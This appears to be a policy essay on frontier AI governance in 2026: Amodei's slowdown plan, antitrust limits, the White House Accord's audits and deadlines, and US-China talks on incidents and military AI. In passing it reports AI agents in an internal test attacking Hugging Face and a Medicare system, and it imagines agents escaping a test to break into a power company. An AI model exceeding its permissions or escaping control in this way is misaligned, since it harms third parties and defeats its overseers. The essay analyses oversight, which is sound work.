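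Amodei would also slow China down through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This could give the US more time but makes his third step harder, because Beijing has little reason to slow down together with a country that is also trying to hold it back. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called his essay an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

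### Voluntary restraint, antitrust and self-interest

Companies that want to slow down may do so without anybody's permission, as David Sacks argues, and two of them have. But a company that waits alone loses customers to the companies that don't. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everybody could be 90, which gives a rough idea of how much longer a company will wait if its rivals have to wait too.

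Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can hold back a product when it sees a problem, but this doesn't help when the company misses the problem or when the danger comes from a model it is still testing. Musk, who supports Amodei, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies can withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so withholding a release would not have stopped them.

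If the companies tried to slow down together, they could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to delay better products looks much like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies can usually agree on technical safety standards and share information about attacks, so agreeing on common tests carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

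Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support. Congress could write an antitrust exemption, or impose the limit itself so that the companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The obstacle is therefore mostly political, because the president would have to want the agreement.

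Many critics distrust the proposal because it comes from Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Amodei wants to write the rules for a race his company is winning. Hot Air, a conservative blog, goes further and claims that the outside auditors would come from a movement that Anthropic and its associates control. The links between AI safety groups and AI companies don't justify leaving the companies unchecked, but they are a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators, or at least license them, which Amodei's plan allows for the testers.

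A uniform speed limit would tend to keep the leading companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. But the leader also has the most to lose from a limit on using its best models for research. The case for slowing down does not depend on Amodei's motives, since Hinton, Sanders and Britain's AI Security Institute share much of his worry and do not sell AI models.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, prefers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He agrees with many of the proposals in the second essay, but the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now calls passing his five elements one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing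 strong laws, and suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and ask whether the company supports it.

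## What companies and rival states have promised

No federal law or treaty limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI, so much depends on promises. A promise can be judged by whether it is specific enough for people to agree on what would break it, whether outsiders can check that it is kept, and whether breaking it has consequences.

Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "prioritise safety", but anyone can check on 2 March whether it kept a promise to publish an auditor's report by 1 March. The company may still face no penalty for missing the date. Asking whether a breach can be detected and penalised only tests whether a promise is reliable, and a company can make a very reliable promise to do something useless.

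### The Accord and its signatories

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has about one page of text and a page of signatures. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) explains, which is presumably why the White House listed SpaceX in December. Huang has since left Nvidia, but the company still took part in the December meeting, so it seems to regard the promise as its own.

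Several executives who came to the White House that day did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Microsoft and Amazon matter most here because both train their own large models. Foreign developers are also outside the Accord.

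The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four have disclosed incidents involving their models since July, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

The text makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that the companies agreed to:

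1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
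4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The word "training" is the best part of this, because it covers the period before release that Trump's June order on early access leaves out.

### What the auditors would check

The four layers look a lot like the way American companies control their accounts. A company has its own financial controls, an outside auditor tests them, and a committee of independent directors hears the auditor's findings. Clayton, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows this system well.

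But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that somebody else wrote. Under the Accord, an AI auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company's control is that an engineer reads a random 1% of its agents' messages every Friday. The auditor can confirm that she does so and write a favourable report without asking whether 1% is enough.

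Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. The companies promised to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. They have useful experience to share, but they would also be writing the standards used to test them.

Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other work an auditor may do for a client and created a board to inspect auditors. Nobody inspects AI auditors, and there are very few of them. Even METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack, depends on companies for access to their models.

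The board committee will also have more power at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors he is unhappy with. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that the company says can delay a release.

Another problem with the Accord is that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had previously promised to, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI's committee is an example. The Accord may therefore change the most at whichever companies had done the least, which has some value, but not all four layers are new protection.

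### The dates set in December

The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies and set some. CNA lists them, citing the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the promise is, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
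| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways" | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

This is an improvement, because a journalist can call all six companies on 1 January and ask who their auditor is. Oddly, though, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for an auditor to check. Because these standards are "internal", the six companies could end up with six different minimums.

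The weakest wording covers the board review. A company that "aims" to hold a meeting and doesn't has arguably kept its word.

The White House's statement, as reported, sets no deadline for the first auditor's report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, not disclose the auditor's name, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet every deadline. The auditor would have much to review in that time, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Common Dreams.

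The SIF's term probably ends on 12 February, twelve days after the last of these deadlines. Unless Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, extends it or hands the work to an agency, the companies' promises will be to a group that no longer exists.

### What breaking the Accord would cost

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but courts enforce the Constitution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) of Axios sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

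Trump responds that other laws already apply. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," he told reporters, according to the Associated Press. Those laws do cover fraud and deliberate hacking, but they are much less applicable to an attack that nobody at the company intended, and a prosecutor can't charge a company merely for having a lax auditor.

Consumer law may reach further. When Joe Biden obtained similar voluntary pledges from AI companies in July 2023, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them. If so, the December dates should be easier to enforce than the September text, because it is easier to check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its controls were "robust". The commission would still have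 to show that the promise mattered to customers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may hesitate because he is also a vice chair of the SIF.

The White House can also punish a company informally, by excluding it from contracts or embarrassing it. The June export letter to Anthropic showed how much damage one department can do in a day. But officials can do the same to a company that keeps its promises, so the threat is a poor incentive to keep them.

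### Self-regulation and its critics

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued against relying on such promises long before the Accord. After companies made their 2023 pledges to the Biden White House, he asked it to extend them to more products but wrote that "responsibility ultimately lies with Congress to develop laws". Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) explains why he and others were wary. For about eight years, technology companies had answered each proposed law on political advertising, privacy or content moderation with a new promise, and the bills had died.

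More than three years later, Congress has still not passed a broad AI law. Warner answered the usual objection about China two weeks before the Accord, in the PBS News interview *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). On the day of the Accord, his fellow Democrat Elizabeth Warren more bluntly called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

David Sacks, the former AI czar, defends the Accord as better than waiting for an international agreement. He is right that it was faster, since six companies signed it in an afternoon, while the United States and China have agreed on little beyond a name for their talks.

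Sacks's defence works against people who think only a treaty will do, but not against the case for an ordinary American law. Warner isn't proposing to wait for China, and Congress could require every one of the Accord's audits next year without China's agreement.

A better defence of the Accord is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. Congress might learn what to require from a year of voluntary audits, but only if the companies published the auditors' findings, including embarrassing ones, which they have not promised to do.

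Some signatories make only modest claims for the Accord. Zuckerberg called it a start. Amodei said "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but he also told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Outside experts disagreed about the Accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Associated Press that it balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia thought it relied too much on self-policing when the consequences of each hacking incident would grow.

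### Binding alternatives

U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois has a law on audits for AI developers. California requires incident reports and can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a violation. Unlike the Accord, a state law doesn't let a company withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient, and the state can take the company to court.

Trump has been trying to get rid of such laws. He signed an order against them on 11 December 2025, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). The order set up a team of Justice Department lawyers, whose work the department's new task force has taken over. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting AI companies from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

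An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. Companies must obey the state law unless Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down. The usual legal argument against such laws is that a state may not burden trade with the rest of the country, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states must raise pigs if the pork is sold in California.

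The Accord makes the administration's position even more awkward. Trump signed it alongside others, and its signatories call these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If his lawyers now sue Illinois, they will have to explain why it is an intolerable burden for a state to require the audits he called critical when companies volunteered for them. They could fairly say that fifty different kinds of audit would be wasteful, which is a good reason for a federal law.

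Such a law still looks unlikely, though slightly less so than before November. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker until the new Congress meets in January, prefers voluntary commitments. The Democrats who replace his majority will want binding rules, but they will need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that an ordinary bill requires in the Senate, and then Trump's signature.

A bill that makes the Accord compulsory probably has the best chance of passing. The text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An audit costs a company far less than a pause in training. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News after his November trip to Asia that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

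The risk for supporters of regulation is that Republicans would surely demand an end to state AI laws in return. A federal law that cancelled the Illinois and California laws and required only vague audits could leave companies with fewer real obligations than they have now. Much would depend on whether the law specified who writes the standards and who can read the reports.

### The incident channel

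Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI. The American announcement of 25 September called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presented this as a term both sides had agreed on, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of its own term.

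The disagreement is harmless as long as officials know they are talking about the same thing. They would be wise to check, because the two phrases translate so differently into Chinese.

A channel between the American and Chinese governments could be very useful in an emergency. For example, an American company's AI agents might escape from a test and break into a power company in Guangdong. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American servers and have no way of knowing that no American official had ordered it. If someone in Washington could call within the hour, explain whose agents they were and tell the Chinese how to block them, the two governments would probably avoid a crisis.

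For this to work, Washington has to know about the attack first. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and far longer to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. American companies' reports to their own government are still largely voluntary, so the speed of the channel to Beijing depends on how quickly company engineers and lawyers act. China has a small advantage because most of its companies have to report a serious incident within hours.

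A crisis hotline also needs someone to answer it, and it will fail when it is needed if one side ignores it whenever it is angry. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

Judged by the three tests, the channel does moderately well on checking, because each government will know whether the other answers its calls. It does badly on being specific, because neither side has published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the office that takes the call. The consequence of ignoring the channel would be that the other side stops calling too, which matters only once the channel has proved useful.

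The short agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 is a good example from an earlier period. For years their warships had harassed and sometimes hit each other. The agreement set out which manoeuvres captains should avoid and which signals they should use, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints. It had no inspectors and didn't need them, because each navy could see when the other's captains broke the rules and could do the same to them the following week. Most AI incidents are much harder to see, so this kind of enforcement would be more difficult for AI.

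### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Press reports described an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day without saying what they were.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the only detailed point on CNBC on 20 November. He said the two leaders want a human involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and have ruled out letting SI act on its own in "major military actions". Neither government appears to have put this in a written statement.

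China's public account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it describes a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention armed forces, so it could equally refer to civilian AI such as chatbots.

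| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written: humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written: the same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken: humans in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Xi's remarks: prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

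Bessent's sentence also contains two different promises, one covering "any" military decision that AI makes and the other only "major" actions. For decades, American warships have carried guns that can track and fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would take too long to approve the shot. Firing them automatically would break the first promise but not the second.

Under the second promise, an admiral who approves the launch of 5,000 drones and leaves them to choose their targets would count as "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

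Monitoring would be very difficult even if both wanted it. A drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an engineer can turn the first into the second with a software update. Satellite images, which can be used to count missile silos, don't show how a drone is configured.

Neither side seems to be giving up much. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, already required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it did not ban autonomous weapons. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Congress could make human responsibility a legal duty for the United States. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in warfare, but neither has passed.

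The point still has some value. Officers who want to keep a person in charge can now quote their president, at least in the United States and possibly in both countries. The officials in the new dialogue could also make the vague agreement precise if they are told to and have a text to start from.

### The nuclear understanding of 2024

Biden and Xi made a narrower and firmer commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not taken this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

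The White House's summary affirmed the need for human control over nuclear decisions and added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese government's summary repeated the position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland that May, about six months before the agreement, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

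That sentence is more specific than anything reported from Shenzhen. A launch decision is a single, identifiable act, so nobody has to decide whether it counts as "major". But compliance is no easier for outsiders to check, because neither country will show the other its launch procedures.

The promise was also easy to make. The United States had already adopted the same policy for itself in 2022, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese leader who wants to hand control of his nuclear weapons to a computer. Both countries are therefore likely to keep the promise, but it probably changed very little. It also doesn't cover AI that warns of incoming attacks, which could push a president into a terrible decision even if the decision is still formally his.

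Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons. It would be more important than the 2024 understanding if the two governments wrote it down and defined its terms. So far, the 2024 understanding is the only one of these military promises whose existence both sides have clearly confirmed.

### Why Trump could agree to this and reject "globalist regulation"

Trump also used his visit to Shenzhen to reject "globalist regulation" of AI. Most of that position is consistent with agreeing on guardrails in the same city.

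The military point concerns what two armies do. It doesn't limit the products American companies sell or create an international body with inspectors, a budget or votes for other countries. Trump seems to object mainly to other people making rules for American companies. Two presidents can reach an understanding informally, and either can drop it without anyone's consent. What Bessent described doesn't include Russia, although Trump later met with Xi and Vladimir Putin together.

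Asked how Washington could work with China on military AI and still win the race, Bessent said that the two matters were "very different" and that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". Biden and Xi had kept them separate in much the same way. In Lima, Xi complained about American export controls but still agreed to the nuclear sentence. In 2026, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the two countries' presidents met.

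Each country is less likely to keep a human in the loop if it thinks the other's machines will react faster, so competition could gradually weaken the promise to do so.

Bessent also made a large mistake in defending the race. He argued that American labs had to stay ahead because "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", but OpenAI's agents carried out the best-documented attack of the year. A government that blames every attack on Chinese models will be slow to use a channel meant partly for reporting American accidents.

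Trump told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that they would work on them together. This is harder to reconcile with his other remarks. In late September he had promised to "never stifle" the technology and had said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing it. Taken literally, the Fox News remark means that he would discuss with Xi the kind of rules for AI companies that he has refused to discuss with Congress.

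He may have changed his mind, but more likely he was describing a friendly conversation in friendly terms, and he went on to repeat his usual claim that whoever wins AI wins. The remark would deserve more weight if a draft rule followed it.

### Since Shenzhen

There is no public report of either government using the incident channel. It may still be working, since there may have been nothing to report and governments don't usually announce such calls. But neither has published the basic details, such as who staffs it, that would suggest a working line. The September announcement promised another exchange by November. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as that exchange, but it was a poor substitute for a meeting of the engineers and duty officers who would have to use the channel.

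The next opportunity is the G20 summit, which Trump is due to host near Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Xi attends, it will be their fourth meeting of the year. By early December, neither side seemed to have announced anything on AI for the summit. Even one sentence in a joint written statement repeating what Bessent said on television would be progress, and a definition of "major military actions" would be a much larger step.
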